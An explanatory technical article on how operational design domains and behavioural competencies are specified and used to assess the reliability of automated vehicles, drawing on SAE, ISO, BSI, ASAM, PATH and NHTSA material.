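# Operational Design Domains and Behavioural Competencies in Assessing the Reliability of Autonomous Systems

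## What an operational design domain is and why reliability depends on it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. For a driverless taxi, it might include certain streets of one city, at speeds up to 60 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or light rain. The term comes from automated driving, but people who build aircraft, trains, ships and robots work with similar limits. A behavioural competency is something the system must be able to do in those conditions, such as giving way to a pedestrian or pulling over for an ambulance. Anyone who calls an automated system reliable assumes a particular ODD and set of competencies, usually without stating them.

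A driverless car may drive for months on a dry suburban street, keeping to its lane, halting at stop signs and waiting while children cross. If half a metre of water then covers the street, the same car, with the same software and nothing broken, may slow down and drive in, as an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi did on a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The car was reliable on the dry street, as far as anyone could tell, but not in the water. Its reliability therefore cannot be stated without specifying the conditions, and an average over both conditions would mostly reflect how often the street floods.

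### Reliability, and how it differs from safety

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function without failure under stated conditions, for a stated exposure such as a number of hours, kilometres or trips. The conditions are part of the definition, so a reliability figure that omits them is incomplete.

A car's reliability can depend heavily on the conditions it drives in, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car fails on average once in 10,000 km on dry roads and once in 100 km in heavy rain. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per kilometre (a simplification, since real failures tend to cluster), the probability of driving a distance d without a failure is e^(−λd). Over 100 km, that is about 99% on dry roads and 37% in heavy rain. In a city where 1% of all kilometres are driven in heavy rain and the rest on dry roads,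 the average rate is 0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/100, or roughly one failure in 5,000 km. In a city where the share of heavy rain is 10%, the same car fails about once in 920 km.

The maker could also exclude heavy rain from the ODD. The figure then returns to one failure in 10,000 km in either city, but the car must stay parked in heavy rain. That may well be a sensible trade-off. However, the better figure holds only if the car recognises heavy rain in time to stop operating in it, and it covers fewer driving conditions than the passengers may have had in mind.

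Safety, the absence of unacceptable risk of harm, is a different property from reliability. A robotaxi that halts for every plastic bag in the road is unreliable but may still be safe. SAE International, the engineers' association that maintains the standard vocabulary of driving automation, gives a similar example in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A driverless vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed. But stopping is not always safe, since a car at a standstill in the fast lane of a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it.

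A car can also do exactly what its specification prescribes on every trip and still be dangerous because the specification left out floods, so it is important to define what counts as a failure. SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably performing its share of the driving. This definition fits a dead radar sensor or a burst tyre better than a car that drives into a flooded street, where every component may have worked as its designers intended. A passenger would still call that a failure, and an assessment of reliability should too. The required function therefore has to include the behaviour that people expect of the car, as well as the health of its parts.

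### The driving task and the levels of automation

The 2021 document, usually called J3016, breaks driving down into parts. The dynamic driving task (DDT) is the real-time work of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Watching the surroundings and responding to them are together called object and event detection and response (OEDR). Choosing the destination or departure time is strategic and falls outside the DDT. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire DDT on a sustained basis, so an emergency brake that intervenes for only a second is not an ADS.

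The system also needs a fallback, which is the response when it cannot continue because of a failure or an ODD exit. An ODD exit occurs when a condition of the ODD ceases to hold while the car is driving. In a fallback, either a human takes over driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or, in some designs, return to the depot. The United Nations rules of 2026 use MRC to mean "mitigated risk condition", and the definition is not quite settled. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a British paper on open questions about it among the working papers for October 2026.

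SAE International treats the driving task and the fallback as distinct functions and notes that a system able to perform one may not be able to perform the other. This matters for reliability because a car might drive well for a year yet have no safe way of stopping when its main computer fails, and that year of driving would provide almost no evidence about whether it could stop safely.

J3016 is best known for its six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, which sort systems by who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise throughout and supply the rest of the OEDR, so the resulting reliability is that of the car and driver together. A Level 3 system performs the entire driving task within a limited ODD, but relies on a person who is ready to take over when it issues a request. It keeps driving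 for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system also has a limited ODD, but it performs its own fallback and reaches an MRC without help. A Level 5 system has an unlimited ODD, meaning it can drive wherever and whenever a competent human driver reasonably could.

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 depends on the ODD. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when a shoulder is free, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot guarantee such a stop in every case within their ODD.

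The levels of driving automation do not rank cars by technical sophistication or reliability. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai goes driverless in Las Vegas*, a report on the Level 4 robotaxis that Hyundai's joint venture Motional runs there, cites experts who think that Level 4 can in some respects be easier to develop than a supervised system that has to work on any city street. A limited operating area lets the developers concentrate on one road network and its traffic patterns. Shrinking the ODD therefore removes part of the difficulty of driving without a human, and the level alone does not show how much.

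### The J3016 definition

J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions "under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof ...". Its examples include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

An ODD describes the conditions a car is designed to operate in, so it records what the makers intended. It does not measure what the car can do, let alone certify that the car is safe in those conditions. A car may perform well outside its ODD, by luck or because it was engineered with a margin, and it may fail inside. Calling the ODD the region where a system "works", as people sometimes do, assumes what tests and operating records are supposed to establish.

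Because the definition includes the words "or feature thereof", one vehicle may have several ODDs, such as one for a Level 3 feature that handles motorway traffic jams and another for a Level 4 parking feature. SAE International calls the pairing of a level with an ODD a usage specification, and a reliability claim should be made about that pairing. SAE's examples are narrow. In one, a vehicle operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. In another, a truck collects parts at a sea port and delivers them by a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only during the day.

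J3016's list of conditions is also open-ended ("including, but not limited to"), and the standard imposes no requirements, so a manufacturer could satisfy the definition with a single sentence. Other standards supply the taxonomies that turn such a sentence into a specification that can be checked.

The definition also does not set an exact boundary. In one J3016 example, a Level 3 motorway feature needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by using its map and the vehicle ahead until they return. When they later disappear for longer, fallback is needed and the feature prompts the human to take over. A passing change in conditions therefore need not be an ODD exit, and under J3016 the ADS determines when a change calls for fallback. This is practical because lane lines often fade, but it also means that the system under assessment partly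 determines which kilometres lie inside its domain, which complicates any later count of failures there.

SAE International issued J3016 in January 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms* (2014) fully defined only the higher levels and described the lower ones as points of reference. Revisions followed in 2016 and 2018, and SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) jointly produced a further edition in 2021. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, describes how J3016 began by settling common terms and later took more account of the human roles. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main changes in 2021 were a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. The core sentence of the ODD definition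 did not change. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes the definition from the 2018 edition, and its core sentence is identical to the one in the 2021 edition.

A newer edition is being prepared. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards body, gives August 2023 as the start of work on a successor to ISO's version. The agenda for a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "SAE J3016-2026" as an item for discussion. The agenda gives only the title, so it is unclear whether the definition of an ODD changes. The wording quoted above is from the 2021 edition.

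### The designed, the target and the current domain

Two further terms distinguish the real conditions a system may face from those described in its ODD. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of real conditions that a system may meet where its operator deploys it. BSI (2023), which takes the term from the international standard ISO 34503, notes that a TOD may contain conditions outside the ODD. The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions the system is in at a given moment.

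Suppose a company builds a small shuttle with an ODD of daylight, dry roads or moderate rain, speeds up to 40 km/h, and streets with or without tram tracks. A hill town buys the shuttle. The town's TOD has no trams, but it includes dark winter afternoons, river fog, and a low road that floods about twice a year. One November afternoon, the COD is daylight, moderate rain, wet cobbles and slow traffic, so the shuttle is within its ODD. When fog comes up an hour later, the COD changes and the shuttle is outside its ODD, but the TOD stays the same because it already included fog.

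The company's tests on tram tracks don't help this town, however many there were. The town needs evidence that the shuttle is reliable in the conditions where the ODD and the TOD overlap, plus some assurance about what it does when the COD moves outside that overlap. If fog is common, the shuttle might be perfectly reliable within its ODD and still be out of service for half of November.

Separating the terms also helps locate mistakes. The company may have defined the ODD badly, for instance by including all "moderate rain" when the sensors can handle only part of it. The operator may have missed the road by the bridge when surveying the TOD. Or the shuttle may wrongly assess its COD and keep driving in fog it has not detected. These mistakes look much alike to a bystander, but they need different fixes, and the first two can happen when nothing is wrong with the vehicle.

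### Behaviour and evidence

A reliability claim must specify the system's behaviour as well as its operating conditions. A behavioural competency is the capability to carry out a goal-directed behaviour in stated ODD conditions, judged against stated acceptance criteria. For example, "gives way to a pedestrian who steps onto an unmarked crossing, in rain, at up to 40 km/h, without coming closer than two metres" comes closer to this definition than "handles pedestrians", which states no conditions or criteria. Two observers could agree on whether the car had met the more detailed description.

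To test a competency, engineers need a scenario, which describes how a traffic situation unfolds. A scenario can be a single sentence or a script that specifies every speed and distance. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, behaviours or combinations that the tests have exercised, and it depends heavily on who defined the set. An operational profile describes how often the system meets each kind of condition in use. The earlier calculation used a crude profile, the share of kilometres driven in rain, and raising that share from 1% to 10% changed the failure rate more than fivefold.

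A safety case brings this material together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Because it concerns safety, it does not by itself show that the car will complete its trips. But it depends on the same specification, because without a stated environment the argument has no definite subject.

Someone who hears that a driverless car is reliable can therefore reasonably ask under which conditions, at which behaviours, and what evidence there is for the cases nobody tested. The makers can answer the first two questions by listing the conditions and behaviours, which is laborious but possible. The third is harder, because even the hill town's modest shuttle will meet more combinations of light, rain, road and traffic than anyone could test beforehand.

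## How an operational design domain is specified

Engineers need terms that everyone interprets the same way before they can list the conditions their vehicle is designed for. If one company writes "moderate rain" and another writes "bad weather", a town council comparing their shuttles can't tell whether the limits differ. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023), supplies a shared vocabulary for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Much of it comes from a British forerunner, PAS 1883, published as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). PAS 1883 sorted operating conditions into three branches, which ISO kept, and gave many of the conditions units. BSI has since withdrawn that edition and replaced it with *Operational design domain* (BSI, 2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

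### From three branches to millimetres of rain

The first branch, scenery, covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions, signs and roadworks. It includes fixed objects that change state, such as traffic lights and bridges that open for ships. The second branch, environmental conditions, includes weather, airborne particles, light, and the radio and satellite connections that a car may depend on. The third branch, dynamic elements, covers other road users and the automated car itself, including the car's speed.

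Each branch divides further. Scenery includes the drivable area, whose surface may be icy, snow-covered, wet or flooded. Khastgir separates standing water, which collects in a dip, from a flooded road, where water arrives faster than the drains can carry it. The taxonomy therefore included flooded roads years before the robotaxi drove into one in San Antonio. However, it doesn't specify the depth at which water becomes too deep, so each maker has to choose a limit.

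The hierarchy extends to details such as the intensity of rain, which Khastgir expresses in millimetres per hour, with optional bands: light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and cloudburst above that. An ODD must also specify the time and area over which the intensity is averaged, because rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. A car may therefore meet a much heavier burst than the official figure. Wind needs both an average and a gust value. Fog is measured by the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. The snowfall bands are the weakest because they depend on how far a person can see, which a car cannot measure directly.

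An author may specify an operational design domain at any level of the hierarchy, but under PAS 1883, naming only a general attribute includes everything beneath it. A manufacturer that lists only "roundabouts" therefore commits to handling mini-roundabouts and double roundabouts, with and without traffic lights.

The PEGASUS model, from a German research project on testing automated motorway driving, sorts much the same material into six layers:

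1. the road's geometry and surface
2. roadside structures such as signs and barriers
3. temporary changes to either of these, such as roadworks
4. movable objects and their manoeuvres
5. weather and light
6. digital information such as maps and radio messages

ISO places the contents of the first three layers under scenery and treats connectivity as an environmental condition. The more important difference is that PEGASUS, as a model for describing scenarios, includes how a lorry moves in its fourth layer, whereas ISO separates the ODD from the scenario and puts the lorry's behaviour in the scenario. Engineers can still base an ODD on the layers. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) does this and derives 21 driving behaviours from the resulting ODD. The choice of model mostly affects where a fact is recorded, although giving roadworks their own layer is a useful reminder that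 lane widths and signs can change overnight.

### Permitted, excluded and conditional

The simplest ODD is a checklist with "yes" or "no" beside each attribute. Khastgir notes that a checklist is easy to fill in but can miss dependencies, such as a car being allowed on motorways only when it is not raining. Written sentences can express these dependencies. One of his examples sets a maximum speed of 70 mph without rain and 40 mph with it. ISO therefore provides for inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, and requires objective boundaries.

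PAS 1883 includes a real example, an off-road trial by the Capri project in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The trial permitted wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm/h. The rain limit falls inside the "heavy" band, which runs from 7.6 to 50 mm/h, so a limit expressed only in named bands would have had to be set at one of those two figures. The example is less precise about snow and standing water. The checklist allows the vehicle to drive through them at "small depths only", with no figure in centimetres, and the written version permits both without any restriction on depth.

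An ODD also needs a rule for conditions that its author did not mention. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers that writes data standards, discusses two defaults in the concept paper for its OpenODD format. Under a permissive default, everything not excluded is inside the ODD, whereas under a restrictive default, a blank ODD allows nothing. In ASAM's example, a permissive ODD that leaves out lane width implies that an ordinary car can drive in a lane 1.5 metres wide.

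The restrictive default seems clearly better for a driverless car. If the maker forgets an attribute, a restrictive default rules out some trips, while a permissive one lets the car drive in conditions that nobody considered. But neither default covers road conditions that no attribute in the taxonomy describes.

### An ODD for a small-town robotaxi

The following ODD is for a hypothetical Level 4 robotaxi in a small town. The thresholds are also invented, though several follow the bands in PAS 1883. The default is restrictive, so any condition not explicitly included is outside the ODD.

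| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 40 km of mapped streets in the town | All other streets |
| Roads and junctions | Streets with limits up to 50 km/h; T-junctions, crossroads, mini-roundabouts | Motorways, rail crossings |
| Road surface | Asphalt, dry or wet | Ice, snow, cobbles, gravel |
| Standing water | Up to 5 cm deep | Deeper water, flooded roads |
| Rainfall | Up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Heavier rain, any snowfall |
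| Visibility in fog or smoke | At least 150 m | Below 150 m |
| Air temperature | 3 °C or above | Below 3 °C |
| Light | Day and night | None |
| Traffic | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, animals | Trams |
| Own speed | Up to 50 km/h | Above 50 km/h |

Two conditional limits apply on top of the table:

- **Rain rule:** in rain above 2.5 mm/h, the robotaxi drives at no more than 30 km/h.
- **Night rule:** between sunset and sunrise, it uses only streets with working street lights.

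The temperature limit is a proxy for ice, which is hard to detect from a moving car. It will also keep the robotaxi parked on many cold, dry mornings when the roads are fine. The rain rule limits speed, which the car controls. If a shower starts while the car is doing 45 km/h, it can return to its ODD by slowing down, but it cannot clear fog that takes it outside the ODD. The table gives the limits but not how often each condition occurs, so the town's operational profile has to be recorded separately.

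### Machine-readable formats and automatic checks

Specifications written in prose are prone to errors. A sample text in PAS 1883 permits curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which is two millimetres. The figure makes sense as a curvature, so the intended limit was presumably a radius of at least 500 metres, which a human reader would probably work out but a program would not.

OpenODD is the main attempt at a common format that programs can read. Version 1.0.0, which ASAM (2025) released in April 2025, defines how attributes and rules fit together. Users can write them as YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), as spreadsheets, or in the language ASAM uses for test scenarios. The same model can describe the target and current domains. One proposal in the concept paper treats an ODD as a function that takes a complete description of a situation and returns true or false.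 The rain rule then becomes the condition "rain ≤ 2.5 mm/h or speed ≤ 30 km/h", which is false only when rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h and speed exceeds 30 km/h. Companies have begun to adopt the format. At an ASAM seminar in 2026, an engineering manager at Volkswagen described its use in the group's Level 4 programme, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

A general-purpose language can do a similar job. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) writes the ISO 34503 taxonomy as a set of templates in Pkl, which Apple developed for configuring software. The templates contain types, permitted ranges and some default values. Direction of travel has no default, so omitting it causes an error. In the paper's demonstration, the template caps a lane's speed limit at 30, and Pkl rejects an ODD that sets it to 31. These checks catch typing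 errors and values that someone has already ruled out, but they cannot show whether 30 was a sensible cap. Skoglund and colleagues also admit that the code does not refer to the taxonomy directly, so someone has to translate each term carefully to preserve its meaning.

Two other checks need logic as well as ranges. A consistency check tests whether any situation satisfies the ODD, and a membership check tests whether a particular situation does. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates YAML into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. In the paper's example, a parking assistant needs a parking area longer than 12 metres on a curve, and it must not operate where a puddle or snow lies on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The membership check tests a 13-metre area on a curve with snow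 on the shoulder. The area meets the length and curve requirements, but the snow is excluded, so Z3 finds no solution and the tool reports that the car is outside its ODD. Checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, up to 5,000, even with an ODD of 1,000 variables.

A consistency check shows only that at least one situation satisfies every rule. Suppose someone adds a rule that the small-town robotaxi must drive at 40 km/h or more on the main street, to avoid holding up traffic. In moderate rain, no speed there satisfies both this rule and the rain rule. Z3 would still report that the ODD is consistent, because a dry afternoon satisfies every rule. To find the contradiction, an engineer would have to query Z3 specifically about the main street in the rain.

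Missing measurements cause a similar problem in the membership check. If the description of the parking area leaves out the surface, Z3 can assign a clear one, and the situation passes. It is safer to check whether any value compatible with the measurements would put the car outside its ODD. If one would, the measurements do not establish that the car is inside.

### Where the boundaries come from

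No format helps with choosing the numbers, but they can be worked out from what the sensors and brakes can do. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay τ before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs a distance d = vτ + v²/(2a) to stop. Suppose that in moderate rain the robotaxi reliably detects a pedestrian in dark clothes at 20 metres, reacts within one second and brakes at 4 m/s² on the wet road. At 50 km/h it would need 38 metres to stop, nearly twice the distance available. At 33 km/h it could just stop in time. The makers round this down to 30 km/h, the limit in the rain rule, at which the car needs 17 metres.

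The answer depends heavily on the 20-metre figure, which is a test result with some uncertainty. Detection also declines gradually, with no sudden drop at 2.5 mm/h. The makers set a cutoff anyway because ASAM's format, like most practical uses of an ODD, requires a clear boundary between "inside" and "outside".

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) ties the operational design domain of a remotely driven vehicle to the vehicle's ability to bring itself to a safe stop. This is useful because a road on which the vehicle drives well may have nowhere safe to stop.

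Makers can also base the ODD on risk. Skoglund and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Lee and colleagues that maps geographic regions and builds the ODD from those with acceptable risk. For the robotaxi, this might mean scoring each street and excluding those above a limit. Expected harm is arguably the right basis for the decision, but the method requires estimating the risk of streets where the car has never driven, and errors in those estimates carry over to the ODD's boundary.

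A third approach draws the boundary around conditions that operators have already recorded. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point with one coordinate per attribute. Around each point xᵢ they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), a kernel, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the N kernels into a single score for any condition x:

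α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Two neighbouring points that contribute 0.5 each give a score of 0.75. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Kernel widths depend on the typical gap between neighbouring points, and isolated points get narrower kernels. To set the threshold, the authors hold back some records and choose a value that would wrongly exclude no more than a fixed share of similar conditions, such as 10%. If they know that certain conditions lie outside the ODD, they shrink the most influential kernels until the scores for those conditions fall below a cap.

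They tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded conditions for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. The correct ODD was known in advance, so they could count mistakes on a million test conditions. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the correct ODD, compared with 79% (vertical) and 74% (horizontal) if it had accepted every condition. With the 10% threshold, however, the method accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The 10% applies to conditions like the recorded ones, and the aircraft had never visited large parts of the permitted range.

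The paper compares the kernel method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. A hull can include conditions outside the domain. Under the rain rule, for example, the robotaxi may drive at 50 km/h in rain of 2 mm/h and at 30 km/h in rain of 7 mm/h. A hull around these two points also contains the point halfway between them, 40 km/h in rain of 4.5 mm/h, which the rule forbids. When a region was cut out of the vertical aircraft data, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of it and the kernel method 4%. The kernel method's figure fell to about 0.6% when it also received the region's points as known exclusions.

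These results are more encouraging for a system with a few numerical inputs and plenty of data than for a robotaxi. In an artificial test with five attributes and sparse data, the region that the method drew at a fixed threshold hardly overlapped with the true one under the standard kernel width, though narrower kernels did much better. The small-town ODD has ten attributes, some of them non-numerical. A more basic limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the recorded cars regularly passed the school too fast, the ODD would include doing so. The paper presents the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, to support expert judgement rather than replace it.

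### Koopman and Fratrik's objection

Specifying an operational design domain depends on being able to name the attributes that matter. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) tried to list what a maker should consider when validating an autonomous vehicle, including operating conditions, objects and events, manoeuvres and faults. They offered the list as a start towards a public master list and warned that any such list is unlikely to be complete. Their examples of road users and objects show why, as they include funeral processions, street dining, draft animals, spilled cargo, low-flying aircraft, and people who cannot follow the rules of the road or are exempt from them.

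A situation can be unusual in a way that the ODD specification has no entry for. A funeral procession, for example, consists of motor vehicles, which the small-town robotaxi's ODD permits. Every attribute in the table may be within its limits while twenty cars follow one another through a red light.

Precise limits can also be hard to measure. A camera on the robotaxi can detect that water covers the road but may not be able to tell whether it is 4 or 40 centimetres deep, so the 5 cm limit is hard to apply from the vehicle. The one-minute average for rain poses a milder problem if the nearest gauge is on the other side of town.

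Attributes also combine, and ten attributes with only five values each give almost ten million combinations (5¹⁰). Khastgir advises developers to consider combined weather effects such as high rainfall with strong wind, but two conditional limits cover very few of these combinations. For example, the robotaxi's ODD allows daylight and wet roads but has no rule for the glare that can occur after an evening shower, when a low sun shines straight into the cameras and reflects off the wet asphalt.

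The standards bodies largely accept that an ODD cannot be complete. ISO states that in practice no ODD will cover everything that may occur where the system operates, and concludes that the boundary must be objective and the car must have a fallback for leaving it. ASAM asks for relative completeness, meaning that an ODD should classify every attribute in its chosen taxonomy as inside or outside, while the taxonomy stays open to additions. An incomplete ODD can still be useful under these requirements, but they do not help much with the procession, because the fallback starts only if something detects that the car has left the ODD.

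A stronger reply is to take most of the objects off the list. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), guidance from the French transport ministry, leaves hazards and the system's responses out of the ODD and assigns them to scenarios. Otherwise a car might be highly automated for some hazards and only partially automated for others, and no driver could be expected to know which. The ODD then describes the road, the visibility and similar conditions, and within them the car has to handle any hazard it meets. A manufacturer cannot excuse a collision with a cow on the grounds that the ODD did not mention cows. The long list becomes a list of behaviours and tests, which is just as likely to have gaps. But a gap is now treated as a fault in the car instead of an unstated limit on its ODD, which seems right.

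DGITM requires that the vehicle, or equipment outside it, can observe every attribute. Outside equipment works well for fixed trouble spots, so the town could install a depth gauge at the dip where water collects. For ice, the robotaxi already uses air temperature as a substitute. DGITM also concludes that attributes the system cannot detect do not belong in the ODD. This keeps the specification testable, but the vehicle may still encounter ice if the ODD omits it. When an attribute matters and nobody can measure it, a cautious substitute is better than omitting it, even if the vehicle has to forgo some trips.

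Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), by contrast, find ISO 34503 too detailed for comparing systems and propose a code with six fields in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*. Without the fields for country and additional requirements, the code for the small-town robotaxi is "⋆ | U | NR | v3", meaning all road users, urban roads, day and night in dry or wet conditions without frost, and speeds below 60 km/h. This is useful for a newspaper or a regulator's overview, but it can't support a reliability claim because it omits the rain rule and "urban roads" covers every kind of street surface and marking usual in a city.

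ODDs are therefore still useful despite Koopman and Fratrik's objection, but a failure rate "inside the ODD" averages over whatever the ODD leaves out. A second town might match the first on all ten attributes and have the same rain, yet hold a cattle market in the main street every Thursday. The robotaxi could fail several times as often there without leaving its ODD.

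## How behavioural competencies are specified within a domain

A robotaxi whose ODD permits animals may meet a bullock in the road. The ODD does not specify whether the car should stop and wait, creep past or turn back. The makers specify this with behavioural competencies, which set out what the car must do and how well it must do it. The first competencies gave little more than the name of a behaviour, and engineers took several years to add operating conditions and pass marks.

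### The first lists

California needed a list of behavioural competencies early because a state law passed in September 2012 gave its Department of Motor Vehicles until January 2015 to regulate automated vehicles on public roads. Nowakowski and Shladover write in *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California* that the department had no history of working on technology-intensive subjects. California PATH, the transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, where both worked, drew up a minimum set of things that an automated car should be able to do. Typical items are merging onto a freeway at high speed, responding to changes in the speed limit, and parking on the shoulder. PATH grouped the items by setting (freeways, rural highways, city streets, valet parking and low-speed shuttles), so the competencies depended at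 least roughly on the ODD from the start.

The number of behavioural competencies varies by source. Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018), in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, reproduce a PATH list with 18 items. Rao, Deosthale and colleagues (2021), in *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements Used to Define Driving Scenarios*, describe PATH's paper as a set of 24 requirements, but they also give PATH's list as 28, the number usually associated with US federal guidance. The first 24 entries in Rao and colleagues' table match the 18 items, except that five items are each split in two and roundabouts are added. For instance, detecting an emergency vehicle and responding to it become separate entries. This split is sensible because a car may detect an ambulance and still not give way, but it also means that a longer list need not describe a more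 capable car.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's voluntary guidance from September 2017, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, refers to PATH's minimum set but does not list it. The guidance repeats PATH's warning that these capabilities are "necessary, but by no means sufficient" for public operation. It adds that the full set depends on the system, its ODD and how it reaches a minimal risk condition.

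Waymo published 19 competencies that it uses in testing, in addition to PATH's 28. Together they make up the 47 entries in the table by Rao and colleagues. Waymo's list includes school buses, railway crossings, motorcyclists, faded lane markings and a door left ajar, none of which has its own entry in PATH's list.

Rao and colleagues then chose five driving scenarios to describe in detail, four from records of human drivers' crashes and the fifth, a motorway merge, from the competencies. Fifteen of the 47 competencies fell outside all five scenarios, including roadworks, roundabouts, school buses and obeying a police officer directing traffic. Crash records reflect the mistakes people make, so a list drawn only from them could easily leave out a police officer's raised hand, which few people misread but a driverless car might.

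### From conditions to required behaviour

A list of headings gives no method for working out which competencies a particular car needs. Thorn and colleagues supplied one in their 2018 report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They describe a test along four dimensions: the manoeuvre, the ODD conditions, the objects and events the car must respond to, and any failure that occurs on the way. To find the objects and events, they start from the ODD. Their city robotaxi and its encounter with a pedestrian show the steps:

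1. **ODD attributes:** the car drives on city streets with marked crossings and speed limits up to 72 km/h, in clear, dry weather, by day or at dusk.
2. **Objects and events:** pedestrians use such streets, so one may cross in front of the car, at a marked crossing or elsewhere.
3. **Response:** the car gives way, slows down or stops.
4. **Criterion:** on a test track, the car approaches at 40 km/h while a dummy crosses at 5 km/h. The car passes if it slows or stops until the dummy has left the traffic lanes, without changing lanes to get round it.

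The list of behavioural competencies depends on the ODD. Thorn and colleagues imagine two suppliers of a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. One restricts it to motorways, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The other also allows it on city streets, so that supplier has to show that the feature can deal with pedestrians and cyclists.

The authors prioritise events for testing by how likely each one is and how much harm a wrong response would do. They list 19 behaviours that involve detecting something and responding to it. One is responding to animals, which partly covers the bullock. But the list gives six possible responses to an animal standing in the lane: decelerate, stop, change lane, pass, shift within the lane or shift partly outside it. An engineer still has to decide which response is right in each situation.

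The last step, from response to criterion, is the weakest. In the pedestrian test, experimenters must record how close the car came to the dummy, but there is no minimum distance, so a car that stopped ten centimetres short would satisfy the wording. Several tolerances are given only as "X", and the test conditions exclude rain, fog and a low sun. The report's condensed list of competencies includes responding to a flood but doesn't give the depth of water at which the car should stop. Thorn and colleagues call their lists notional, and the samples are best read as a demonstration of the method.

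### Manoeuvres, behaviours and competencies

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, tried to make such items testable. AVSC (2021) breaks the driving task into an elemental set of behaviours and shows how to derive metrics for them. According to AI Online, the guide builds on the consortium's earlier documents on ODDs and safety metrics. Its definition of a competency includes the parts already described, such as ODD conditions and acceptance criteria, but also requires that the capability be "demonstrated", so a car that could turn left in the rain but has never done so does not yet have that competency.

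*From Operational Design Domain to Action* uses this definition to distinguish manoeuvres, behaviours and competencies, which people often confuse. A manoeuvre is a physical control action, such as braking or steering left. A behaviour has a goal, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. A competency adds the ODD context and the criteria, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h, into a two-second gap, within limits on acceleration and on the distance to other vehicles.

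The terminology is not quite settled. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) point out in *Being good (at driving)* that SAE International's J3164, a vocabulary for vehicle behaviour, defines a manoeuvre as a goal-oriented movement. Under that definition, a lane change is itself a manoeuvre. The disagreement is harmless as long as the specification includes the conditions and the criteria.

### The 21-competency taxonomy

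*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (August 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt at a full list of behavioural competencies. Its authors, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries. They present their 21 competencies as illustrative and say they take no position on what Torc's products can do or what the industry should require.

Eight of the competencies belong to highways, including lane keeping, merging and responding to a car that cuts in. Eight are urban, such as obeying stop signs and turning left across traffic. The other five concern hubs, the freight yards where lorries queue and dock, which earlier lists mostly ignored. Each competency has a template with five fields:

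- the trigger that calls for the behaviour
- the criteria for entering and leaving it
- the objects and events that the vehicle must detect
- the metrics
- the ODD conditions that change the requirements

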